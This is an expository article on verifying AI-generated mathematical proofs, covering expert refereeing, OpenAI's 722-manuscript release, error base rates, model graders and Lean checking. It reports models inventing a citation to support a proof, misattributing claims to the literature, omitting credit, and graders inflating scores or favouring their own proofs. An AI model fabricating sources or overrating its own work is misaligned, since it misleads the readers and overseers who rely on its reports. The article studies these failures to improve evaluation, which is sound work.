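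The authors of the questions suggested referees, and the organizers recruited 30, three for each question. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June, and two or three of them read each solution. They saw animal names instead of the names of the systems. The editors then combined their recommendations into one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | only stylistic objections | 5 |
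| Minor revisions | a few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | a flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | a strategy that may not be salvageable | 19 |

The first two verdicts count as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor or major, the editors had them call it minor if they would trust a specialist to correct it without checking the correction themselves. Under the *RMA* definition, a proof with a minor error might fail because the gap is still there.

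Referees had to give any correct and comprehensible solution a verdict of minor revisions or better, however badly written it was. They agreed that one solution to a topology question would not meet publication standards, but it passed because its arguments were correct.

The third question had no complete answer. Suppose several coins each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. For which p is the total weight of the heads at least p with probability at least p? The contributors could prove that this always holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and thought that settling every p up to 1/3 might be very hard.

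ProofCouncil, a harness from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for a new family of values, and found counterexamples for every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. All three referees recommended minor revisions. A Princeton harness also proved the case p = 1/k, but its answer included the false claim that the inequality holds only for these values and 0. Both of its referees recommended rejection.

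The four systems together produced passing solutions to seven of the ten questions, but no single system solved seven. ProofCouncil solved six and submitted nothing for another because of errors on OpenAI's servers. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have solved that one too. *ProofCouncil* (2026) leaves that question out of its analysis, and *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best score as "six or seven".

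### Invented theorems and missing credit

The failed solutions often covered routine material in meticulous detail but treated the hardest step too briefly, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that doesn't contain the claim. The referees flagged missing or wrong references in more than half of the 39 solutions.

In the question on metric geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the question. The paper contains no such statement. The rest of the proof is trivial given the invented theorem, so a judge who trusted the citation would have had no reason to reject the proof.

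In a subtler case, involving a random differential equation, the same model claimed that a property held everywhere, but the result it cited covers only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions of probability zero. The model described this claim as the key point of its solution. The editors write that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

Sometimes the referees couldn't determine whether a claim was true. ProofCouncil's answer to the question on matroids (structures that generalize linear independence) relied on a claim that it wrongly said was in the literature. The referees spent a lot of time on the claim and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether to grade the answer as a major revision or a rejection. For a different question, one referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's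 proof and fix its problems.

Small fields also make it hard to find judges who are independent of the work. The Möbius band question was a variant of a theorem that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already published. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and two of those solutions didn't cite him. One kept his terminology and labels. One referee, whom the editors say readers can identify from the report, found it "pretty shocking" that a solution cited other papers but not the referee's own. All three solutions passed because correctness mattered most.

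The editors describe no case in which referees' final verdicts split between pass and fail. That is better agreement than most contest graders reach. But the referees worked in the same place and could ask one another mathematical questions, and nine of the 22 failed solutions came from one weak system. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often two experts working alone would agree on a subtle proof.

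### A penalty for wrong proofs

For the third round in October 2026, the organizers began allowing negative scores for wrong solutions, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one (First Proof, 2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct and 0 for a problem that a system declines.

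If every proof scored either 1 or −1, a proof with probability p of being right would earn 2p − 1 points on average, so a system should decline to submit whenever p is below one half. Siege, a harness that Anthropic provided for Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the ten questions and got three of the other five right.

Caution did not help all the other systems. ProofCouncil solved nine questions, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, and Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, none. First Proof states that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more than in June. That would mean ProofCouncil solved seven in June, but the referees had passed only six.

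In First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), thirty experts again graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, but this time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers got a negative average score for exposition. The systems now solve most questions of this kind, but experts still have to work hard to confirm that the solutions are correct.

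### Open problems that were already solved

First Proof's contributors knew the answers to most of their questions. With an open problem, judges also have to decide whether the result is new. Thomas Bloom keeps a database of the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems from that collection. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts, Bloom replied that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

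*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes using Google's Gemini on 700 problems that the database listed as open. Automatic checks narrowed down the candidate solutions, and human experts judged whether the remaining ones were correct and new.

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Seemingly new solution by the model | 5 |
| Solution already in the literature | 8 |
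| Not resolved | 687 |

More than half of the 13 successes were therefore literature searches. Within a week of the paper's first version, Feng and colleagues also reclassified one of the supposedly new solutions, the answer to Problem 935, as an independent rediscovery. Google DeepMind (2026) counts only four autonomous solutions and doesn't explain the difference.

Finding out whether a solution already existed took more effort than checking its correctness, and many technically correct solutions were vacuous because the model had misread a problem or the notation was ambiguous. For example, if a problem asks for a set of whole numbers with some property, and the database omits the condition that the set must be infinite, a set with one element might answer the problem as written. Every step of the proof would be correct, but the result would be of no use to a number theorist. Feng and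 colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without credit.

Checking a proof by computer doesn't show that the result is new, either. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another system translated them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that some of these problems already had solutions, and that Problem 397 was on the 2012 test that China used to select its IMO team.

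Experts often have to give a verdict without being fully confident in it. One problem that ProofCouncil solved came from a member of its own team, so the team asked three outside experts to judge the solution. They considered the results new and the argument "likely correct". The team member and the experts have since verified most of the argument while preparing a paper.

### When most candidates are wrong

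Most of the proofs a careful judge accepts can still be wrong if nearly all the candidates are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proofs are right, and a judge errs on 5% of the right proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. On average, the judge accepts 47.5 of the 50 right proofs and 47.5 of the 950 wrong ones, so half of the accepted proofs are wrong.

In general, if b is the share of candidates that are right and e is the judge's error rate, the share of accepted proofs that are right is

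b(1 − e) / (b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e)

The next table uses e = 5%, which is about what the double grading of contest proofs suggested. Nobody appears to have measured e for research proofs. The last column assumes that the second judge accepts half of the wrong proofs that the first accepted.

| Candidates that are right | Accepted by one judge | Accepted by two independent judges | Accepted by two judges with shared blind spots |
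|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 88% | 42% |
| 5% | 50% | 95% | 66% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% | 90% |
| 44% | 94% | 99.6% | 97% |
| 70% | 98% | 99.9% | 99% |

The first row would apply if a model wrote a proof for each of the 700 Erdős problems and only 13 were right. The fourth row is close to the second round of First Proof, where 17 of 39 solutions passed, and the last row matches GPT-6 Astra's results in the third round. As with the contest judges, a second reader helps much less if both readers tend to miss the same errors.

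Screening proofs before the experts read them also helps, because it raises b. The automatic checks in Feng and colleagues' study did this. However, a wrong proof that survives screening may be more convincing than an average wrong one, which would raise e.

The problem reverses when most candidates are right. If 95% are right and the judge errs 5% of the time, half of the rejected proofs are sound. Mistaken rejections are easier to correct than mistaken acceptances, though, because a judge can support a rejection by pointing to the false line, which others can check quickly, but has no comparably short way to support an acceptance. For example, the First Proof referees supported a rejection by building a counterexample to a lemma.

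### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in a public repository, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced most of the material, which includes partial results toward the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough.

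According to the repository, about 42% of its main results have a Lean proof, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites an OpenAI representative who told Retraction Watch that about 50% of the results were published without full verification. These figures don't quite match, since 42% with a Lean proof leaves 58% without one. The representative may have included other kinds of checking, or counted manuscripts instead of main results.

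OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the revisions, which included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and a fix to an outdated citation. Infobae later cited a report in The Conversation that some of the corrected papers had contained errors that invalidated their conclusions.

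The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody could have read the whole collection so quickly and some of the revisions only clarified the text. The three withdrawals all come from a single mistake. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said he wasn't surprised to see an error spread through several manuscripts. An audit that samples the collection should therefore count families of dependent results rather than single papers.

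Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* also credits the company. But according to Infobae, Scientific American reported that experts had detected the error before the withdrawal. Both accounts could be true if the experts included mathematicians working for OpenAI, or if an outsider reported a problem that the audit then confirmed. The published accounts don't settle the question. Who found the error affects how far one can rely on the company's own checks, though they missed it before publication in either case.

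Mathematicians disagreed about the release as a whole. Michael Douglas of Harvard said it marked the start of "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without Lean verification. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before.

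Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. He was judging the writing, and the proof could still be correct, like the topology solution that passed in June.

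Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. If he meant one of all 30, rather than one of the seven, formalization is much rarer in that area than overall. At the overall rate of 42%, about 12 or 13 of the 30 would have had a Lean proof.

Sutherland's expectation reverses the base-rate problem for readers. If the 42% also applies to the 372 families, about 216 have no Lean proof. If 95% of those are right and judges err 5% of the time, the judges would reject about ten sound results along with ten of the eleven flawed ones. Readers could give up on many more sound results if the texts are as hard to follow as Bauerschmidt and Lee describe.

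### What mathematicians ask of those who publish

The release followed a dispute over OpenAI's September announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations. More than 8,000 people signed a joint statement criticizing the company for rushing and not leaving time to write the work up properly or cite earlier work. The dispute led to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On 29 September, the group recommended that AI companies be more transparent when they publish results, including about the model they used.

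OpenAI consulted the group and says it drew on the group's advice. The company published summaries of some of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used, the number of problems attempted, and rules for revising and citing the papers. It didn't name the model or publish its prompts. The group said the collection includes solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but hasn't endorsed the results.

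The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which 16 researchers from 15 universities published in June, is mainly about the duties of mathematicians. According to the Lorentz Center, which hosted the workshop where it began, the declaration states that mathematicians remain responsible for the correctness, originality and interpretation of their work, and asks them to disclose clearly how they used AI. The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* reports that it also criticizes AI companies for bypassing peer review and using published research without consent.

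Holding someone responsible for a result works well when a mathematician signs the paper, but it is harder with OpenAI's manuscripts, which the company describes as raw research data rather than polished articles. OpenAI promises to withdraw papers it can't fix, but it doesn't claim that anyone has checked every argument. Townsend would have preferred that the company first announce the manuscripts that have Lean proofs.

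One objection to Townsend's proposal is that it would have held back more than half of the main results, including sound ones that others could already build on. Experts who see a proof early can also find its errors early, and peer review before publication wouldn't catch every error. But a company that publishes everything at once leaves readers to decide which papers are worth reading, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming, at about 40 pages.

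The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. A boycott would pressure the company, but it would also remove some of the people best able to find the remaining errors.

Sutherland more modestly asks OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which number in the thousands. The 372 families are about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems, but a judge needs a different base rate, which is how often the model's claimed proofs are wrong before anyone checks them. Some of the other attempts may have ended in an admission of failure, some in a correct but minor result, and some in a confident wrong proof that OpenAI caught. Only the last group shows that rate.

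## How well language models grade proofs

Experts can't read thousands of machine-written proofs, so researchers have language models do much of the grading. They compare the models' verdicts with human ones to find out how far they can trust the models, though the human verdicts are sometimes wrong too.

### Inside a model grader

The simplest grader is a language model prompted with the problem, the proof and grading instructions. The model writes its reasons and then gives a verdict or a score. The prompt can also include a reference solution or a marking scheme. Because a model may grade the same proof differently each time, developers often run the grader several times and take the majority verdict or the median score. A pass rule, such as requiring at least 6 of 7 points, turns scores into verdicts.

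Ma and colleagues tested these choices on the 435 proofs in ProofBench. The table shows the average gap, in points out of 7, between each model's score and the experts':

| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
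| DeepSeek R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

Without extra material, graders mostly gave too many points. On proofs that the experts scored from 0 to 2, o3 gave 1.7 points too many on average. Ma and colleagues think a model can't easily tell how close a proof is to complete unless it knows what a complete one needs. The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution, but some of its benefit comes from showing the grader the experts' scoring convention, since o3 did worse with a newly drafted scheme.

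The best grader in the study, ProofGrader, uses both documents and takes the median of five o3 scores. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average, compared with 0.98 for a typical single run. It came within a point of the experts on 77.7% of the proofs, while two experts came within a point of each other on 87.5%.

The team also read 50 solutions on which the scores from ProofGrader's runs differed greatly from the human score. ProofGrader scored them too high about as often as too low. It overrated proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used advanced methods, even if a central claim was false, and sometimes treated a fatal error as a minor omission. It underrated proofs by deducting points twice for one flaw or by requiring justification for tiny steps.

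### The ceiling set by wrong labels

Suppose that a share e of the human labels is wrong, and that a grader's verdict is truly right with probability a. The grader matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy m is

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With the 5% error rate that Dekoninck and colleagues estimated for the judges of the Open Proof Corpus, this gives:

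| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 98% | 93.2% |
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 80% | 77% |

A perfect grader would score 95%. One that is exactly as good as the human judges would score about 90.5%, which is also how often two judges agree with each other. To estimate true accuracy from a measured score, we can solve the equation for a:

a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

If the grader's errors aren't independent of the human judges' errors, its true accuracy can be anywhere from m − e to m + e, where m is the measured score and e is the fraction of human labels that are wrong. It is m + e if the grader never repeats a human mistake, since every wrong label then counts against it, and m − e if it repeats every human mistake and gets credit for each one. A grader that scored well above 95% on these labels would probably make some of the same mistakes as the judges.

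Wrong labels also distort which kinds of mistakes a grader seems to make. Most wrong labels in the corpus are probably on flawed proofs marked correct, so a grader that finds those flaws will look too strict.

### Yes-or-no verdicts on contest proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues tested 13 models as graders on 292 proofs from the corpus. GPT-5 did best, matching the human label 89.3% of the time in one pass and 90.8% by majority vote over five passes. Human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time, so the team concluded that models judge proofs at a human level.

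This reading is fair for the strongest models, but imprecise. With 292 proofs, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 points either way, and the gap between GPT-5's two results is about four proofs. The human figure also comes from a different set of proofs, all those that two judges graded. Only 36% of the test proofs are correct, compared with 43% of the corpus, although Dekoninck and colleagues argue that using different sets makes little difference because the test proofs are a uniform sample of the corpus.

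If the errors are independent, GPT-5's majority vote has a true accuracy of about 95%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 86% to 96%.

Weaker models were much worse at grading than they look from their scores. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4% on this test, while a program that rejected every proof would be right 64% of the time.

Voting over five attempts raised GPT-5's measured accuracy by only 1.5 points. If its mistakes were random, voting would have removed nearly all of them and raised measured accuracy to almost 95%, the ceiling set by the labels. Most of the mistakes must therefore recur from one attempt to the next, and more votes can't correct those.

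Most models were also worse at judging their own proofs:

| Grader | Accuracy on its own proofs | Average accuracy on three other models' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 80.3% |

A likely reason is that the error that leads a model to write a false step will probably also lead it to accept that step when grading. Ma and colleagues similarly found that each of the three graders they compared was least accurate on proofs from its own model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average and R1 about one point too high, while o3 was slightly too harsh on its own. It is therefore safer to have a different model do the grading.

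Reference solutions made no significant difference here, unlike on ProofBench. With the official solution, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 0.3 points and o3's rose by 2.8. The tasks differ, since a yes-or-no grader only has to find a serious flaw, while a grader that awards partial credit also has to determine how much of the proof is missing.

Dekoninck and colleagues also trained a small model with 8 billion parameters on the human labels. Its accuracy with five votes rose from 71.3% to 88.1%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Some of the improvement may come from learning the judges' convention, and the training proofs were similar to the test proofs. It did less well on other kinds of proof but still beat the untrained model.

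### Averages and single proofs

Luong and colleagues built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it the reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. They used it to score 14 public models on IMO-ProofBench and compared each model's average score with the average that human experts gave it. The linear correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

These correlations don't show that the grader is reliable on single proofs, because each average covers 30 problems and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that the grader's score on a proof differs from the human's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, so it is off by more than 2 points on about a third of the proofs. In an average over 30 problems, the standard deviation shrinks to 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. The models' human averages on the advanced problems range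 from 0.2 to 4.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. The expected correlation is then

r = 1.2 / √(1.2² + 0.37²) ≈ 0.96

So a grader that often misjudges individual proofs could do as well as this one. Correlation also ignores constant bias, so a grader whose scores were always one point above the human averages would still correlate perfectly with them.

Luong and colleagues got a lower correlation, 0.87, for 170 of their internal systems. If these systems were more alike than the public models, random grading errors would make the differences between them harder to detect.

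Their test on single proofs gave much weaker results. In IMO-GradingBench, models sorted 1,000 proofs into four categories of roughly equal size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%. Luong and colleagues point out that the models had no reference solution or guidelines in this test, and that grades for single proofs lose the benefit of averaging. They recommend using automatic grades alongside human ones whenever the result for an individual proof matters.

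Judging a final answer is far easier. A similar grader that only compares final answers matched the human verdict on 791 of 800 solutions.

### University-level proofs

*QEDBENCH* compared seven model graders with human experts on proofs in ten university subjects. It highlights four that clearly inflated scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean inflation was 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick.

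Llama 4 Maverick rejected 9.8% of the proofs, while the experts rejected 32.3%. The model therefore caught at most about 30% of the proofs the experts rejected (9.8/32.3).

Not all model graders inflate scores. When given the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 had almost no bias on ProofBench, and Grayzel found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave olympiad proofs about 0.8 points too few out of 7. Since the bias depends on the model and the material, anyone who uses a grader's raw scores should first compare some of them with human scores.

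Nader and colleagues added a model grader to their test on graduate graph theory. Its average kappa with the three human evaluators was 0.50 for answers to the plain question and 0.57 for answers written step by step. The evaluators' kappas with one another averaged 0.68 and 0.61, respectively. The grader marked GPT-5 right 82% of the time and the humans 81%, but they sometimes disagreed about what was wrong with a proof. On one topic, the humans labeled the errors as made-up claims, while the grader labeled them as a wrong algorithm. Nader and colleagues suspect that the grader has trouble with subtle errors in definitions. With so few proofs, the grader's lower kappas could also be partly due to chance.

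### When the grader and the human disagree

Grayzel had three inexpensive open-weight models grade all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. Each saw the reference solution but not the marking scheme, and had to choose a score of 0, 1, 6 or 7. A proof passed with 6 or more points. The voting rule changed the kind of mistakes the graders made:

| Rule | Matches the human verdict | Share of its passes that the human also passed | Share of the human's passes that it found |
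|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 87.3% | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 84.2% | 71.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 80.1% | 64.0% | 95.3% |
| Two of three must pass the proof | 86.3% | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| All three must pass the proof | 87.9% | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Fail every proof | 65.9% | n/a | 0% |

Requiring a unanimous vote helps when it is important not to pass an incorrect proof, but it rejects more correct proofs. On a sample of 200 proofs, the two better models and the majority vote were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the three models varies between datasets. On ProofBench, Gemma had the highest kappa and DeepSeek the lowest.

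The unanimous rule differed from the human on 121 of the 1,000 proofs. It passed 45 that the human had failed and failed 76 that the human had passed. Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 of these 121 proofs without seeing either verdict. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human on 15 of the 25 proofs that the human had failed and 7 of the 15 that the human had passed, or 22 in total.

With only 40 proofs, 22 is hard to distinguish from chance. But if we apply those proportions to all 121 disputes and assume that GPT-5.5 was always right, about 59 of the 1,000 human labels would be wrong. That is close to the 5% estimate for the Open Proof Corpus, although it leaves out labels where the graders and the human made the same mistake.

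There are good reasons not to treat GPT-5.5's grades as ground truth. It used the same prompt as the three graders, so it would tend to follow the same grading convention, and it may miss some of the same errors. According to Grayzel, its decision typically depended on a single technical question, such as whether an IMO solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The harmonic-number proof that cites Bertrand's postulate raises the same question. A stronger model can't settle it by being better at mathematics, so the rubric has to include the answer.

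Other disputes come from the scale. Of the 45 proofs that only the graders passed, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5. The graders couldn't give those scores and had to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 is a pass. When GPT-5.5 also failed such a proof, it gave 0 or 1 point, on average 2.9 points away from the human score.

### Planted errors

Putting known errors into correct proofs avoids depending on human graders to find the flaws. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) added errors to the official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Math Olympiad. The errors were designed so that a grader should deduct a chosen number of points. Two people independently graded the 48 resulting solutions.

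The team measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 0 and 7 counts 49 times as much as one between 6 and 7. The two people reached 0.76, higher than any of the 20 models tested. The two people gave the same score on 58% of the solutions and came within a point on 85%.

Ospanov and colleagues also propose a new way to spend repeated attempts. For each possible grade from 0 to 7, a model writes a defense of that grade. The same model then rates how fair the defended grade is, over many rounds. In round t, the program picks the grade g with the highest value of

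μ_g + c√(2 ln t / N_g)

where μ_g is the average rating so far, N_g is the number of times the program has tried that grade, and c sets how much it explores. The second term is large for grades it has rarely tried, so a single bad rating doesn't rule a grade out, but most of the effort goes to plausible ones. This raised the weighted kappa by 26.4% over ProofGrader and cut the grading error by 14%.

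The test covers only six public problems. Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a test for finding mistakes in research papers, argues that inserted errors can be esoteric or unnatural. It also observes that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, which can look alike because both may involve only a couple of symbols.

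### Errors in research papers

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* instead tests two verifiers on mathematics papers whose authors later corrected a mistake. Even after eight attempts per paper, both verifiers missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several problems per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may be real mistakes that the authors never noticed or never documented, so the number of unmatched reports is an upper limit on the number of false alarms.

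If a grader rejects a correct proof, an expert may never see it. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore aim to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting at most a small share of the right ones. In their system, OSVerify, one model searches the whole proof and smaller and smaller parts of it for possible errors, including doubtful ones. A second model then decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Nie and colleagues reason that checking one specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof.

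They deliberately used weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the grader to solve. The next table shows the share of wrong solutions that GPT-5 mini rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the right ones:

| Method | Putnam problems | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 0% |
| Voting | 58.1% | 42.6% |
| OSVerify | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The single verdict gets 0% because it rejected too many correct solutions and has no threshold to adjust, so the only way to stay within the limit is to pass every solution.

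These rates determine how many proofs an expert has to read. If a share p of the candidates is right, the average number of readings for each right proof that survives is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F))

where T is the share of wrong proofs that the grader rejects and F is the share of right ones that it rejects. If 5% of the candidates are right and F is 5%, the expert reads about 12.5 proofs per success after voting and 9 after OSVerify. Without a grader it would be 20. In practice, the saving depends on setting the threshold in advance, for example on a small graded sample, and Nie and colleagues don't study how well this carries over to new problems.

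Stronger models may also gain less. Ma and colleagues tried a grader that listed errors before giving a score, which helped o4-mini but made o3 worse.

When run with frontier models, OSVerify has found errors that other reviews missed. Nie and colleagues applied it to 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision. OSVerify also found a major error in GPT-6 Pro's proof of a conjecture about two bases in representation theory, and GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

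This is further evidence that repeated reviews by similar models can miss the same errors. But a list of confirmed errors doesn't show how many false alarms experts dismissed or how many errors OSVerify missed.

### When people see the model's notes

The labels that researchers use to test model graders are less useful if a model influenced them. A judge who reads a model's notes before the proof may be subject to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one sees. The judge may accept a false objection or, more likely, check the proof less carefully when the notes mention no serious problem.

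The judges for the Open Proof Corpus agreed with o4-mini's verdicts about as often after they began seeing its lists of possible problems as they had before. Dekoninck and colleagues concluded from this that the lists introduced no bias.

This check is too weak to support that conclusion. The team introduced the lists after several hundred proofs. If there were 500 proofs without lists and 4,500 with them, and agreement was around 84%, the 95% margin of error on the difference in agreement would be about 3.4 percentage points. If judges abandoned a correct verdict in a tenth of the cases where o4-mini disagreed with them, agreement would rise by about 1.6 points, which the check would probably miss, but the share of wrong labels would grow from 5% to nearly 7%. These extra errors would also raise the measured accuracy of o4-mini and any model that makes the same mistakes.

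The two periods also differed in other ways, any of which could have hidden an effect of the lists. Dekoninck and colleagues added harder problems as the project went on, replaced one of the models that wrote proofs, and revised the instructions. The judges also gained experience.

Agreement is also an ambiguous measure, because it rises both when judges defer to a model and when the model's notes help them find real errors. The judges said the lists made them more accurate, so agreement would probably rise somewhat even without bias.

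A randomized experiment would be more convincing. Judges would see the notes for a randomly chosen half of the proofs, and some proofs would contain a known flaw that the notes leave out. If judges missed this flaw more often with the notes than without them, the notes would be drawing their attention away from it.

Dekoninck and colleagues withheld the lists in the experiments where o4-mini chose the best of several proofs, because its notes would have influenced the verdicts on its own choices. Experts can be influenced in the same way when they audit a model's verdicts instead of grading from scratch. The IMO medalists who agreed with 48 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 verdicts might have agreed less often if they had graded the proofs before seeing the model's verdicts.

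## What a computer-checked proof certifies

Human graders and model graders can overlook the same error, and adding more graders helps less than one would hope. A proof assistant instead checks each inference in a formal proof against fixed rules, however convincing or clumsy the argument looks. Most AI systems that write formal proofs use the proof assistant Lean. Its results are very reliable but apply only to the formal text. People still have to decide how that text relates to the theorem they care about, or to a proof written in English.

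### Statement, proof and kernel

In a Lean file, each theorem consists of a statement and a proof. Both use definitions, most of which come from Mathlib, a large library of formalized mathematics. Mathlib defines a number n as odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1. To prove that the square of an odd number is odd (the fact behind the step that Hardy and Wright left to their readers), the author has to supply a number m and a proof that n² = 2m + 1. Here m = 2k² + 2k works, since (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. If the author supplies m = 2k² + k instead, Lean reports an error.

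People writing Lean proofs rarely spell out all the algebra. They use tactics, which are commands that make Lean search for the missing steps. Tactics are complicated programs and can contain bugs, but this does little harm, because a tactic has to produce an explicit proof for the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks every inference. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but the kernel should reject any wrong proof it produces. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote the file.

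Bugs in the checking software itself are more serious. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a bug that made Lean show a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The usual protection is to run several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

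### What the kernel leaves to people

Several independent kernels can all accept a proof that assumes too much. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* names the three axioms Mathlib uses as propext, Quot.sound and Classical.choice. Roughly, they let mathematicians treat statements that imply each other as equal, treat equivalent objects as equal, and pick an element from any nonempty collection. An author can add another axiom in a single line, even the theorem itself, and the kernel would then accept everything that follows from it.

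Authors can also write "sorry" in place of a proof, which is useful in unfinished work. For example, a list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics includes the Riemann hypothesis, with Mathlib's definition as the statement and "sorry" as the proof. Lean gives a warning but lets other proofs use the theorem. One command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list includes "sorry" if the proof relies on it.

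It is much harder to check statement fidelity, which means that the formal statement expresses the informal theorem. Here are two attempts to state that √2 is irrational:

```
theorem A (a b : ℕ) : ((a / b : ℕ) : ℝ) ≠ √2
theorem B (a b : ℕ) : (a / b : ℝ) ≠ √2
```

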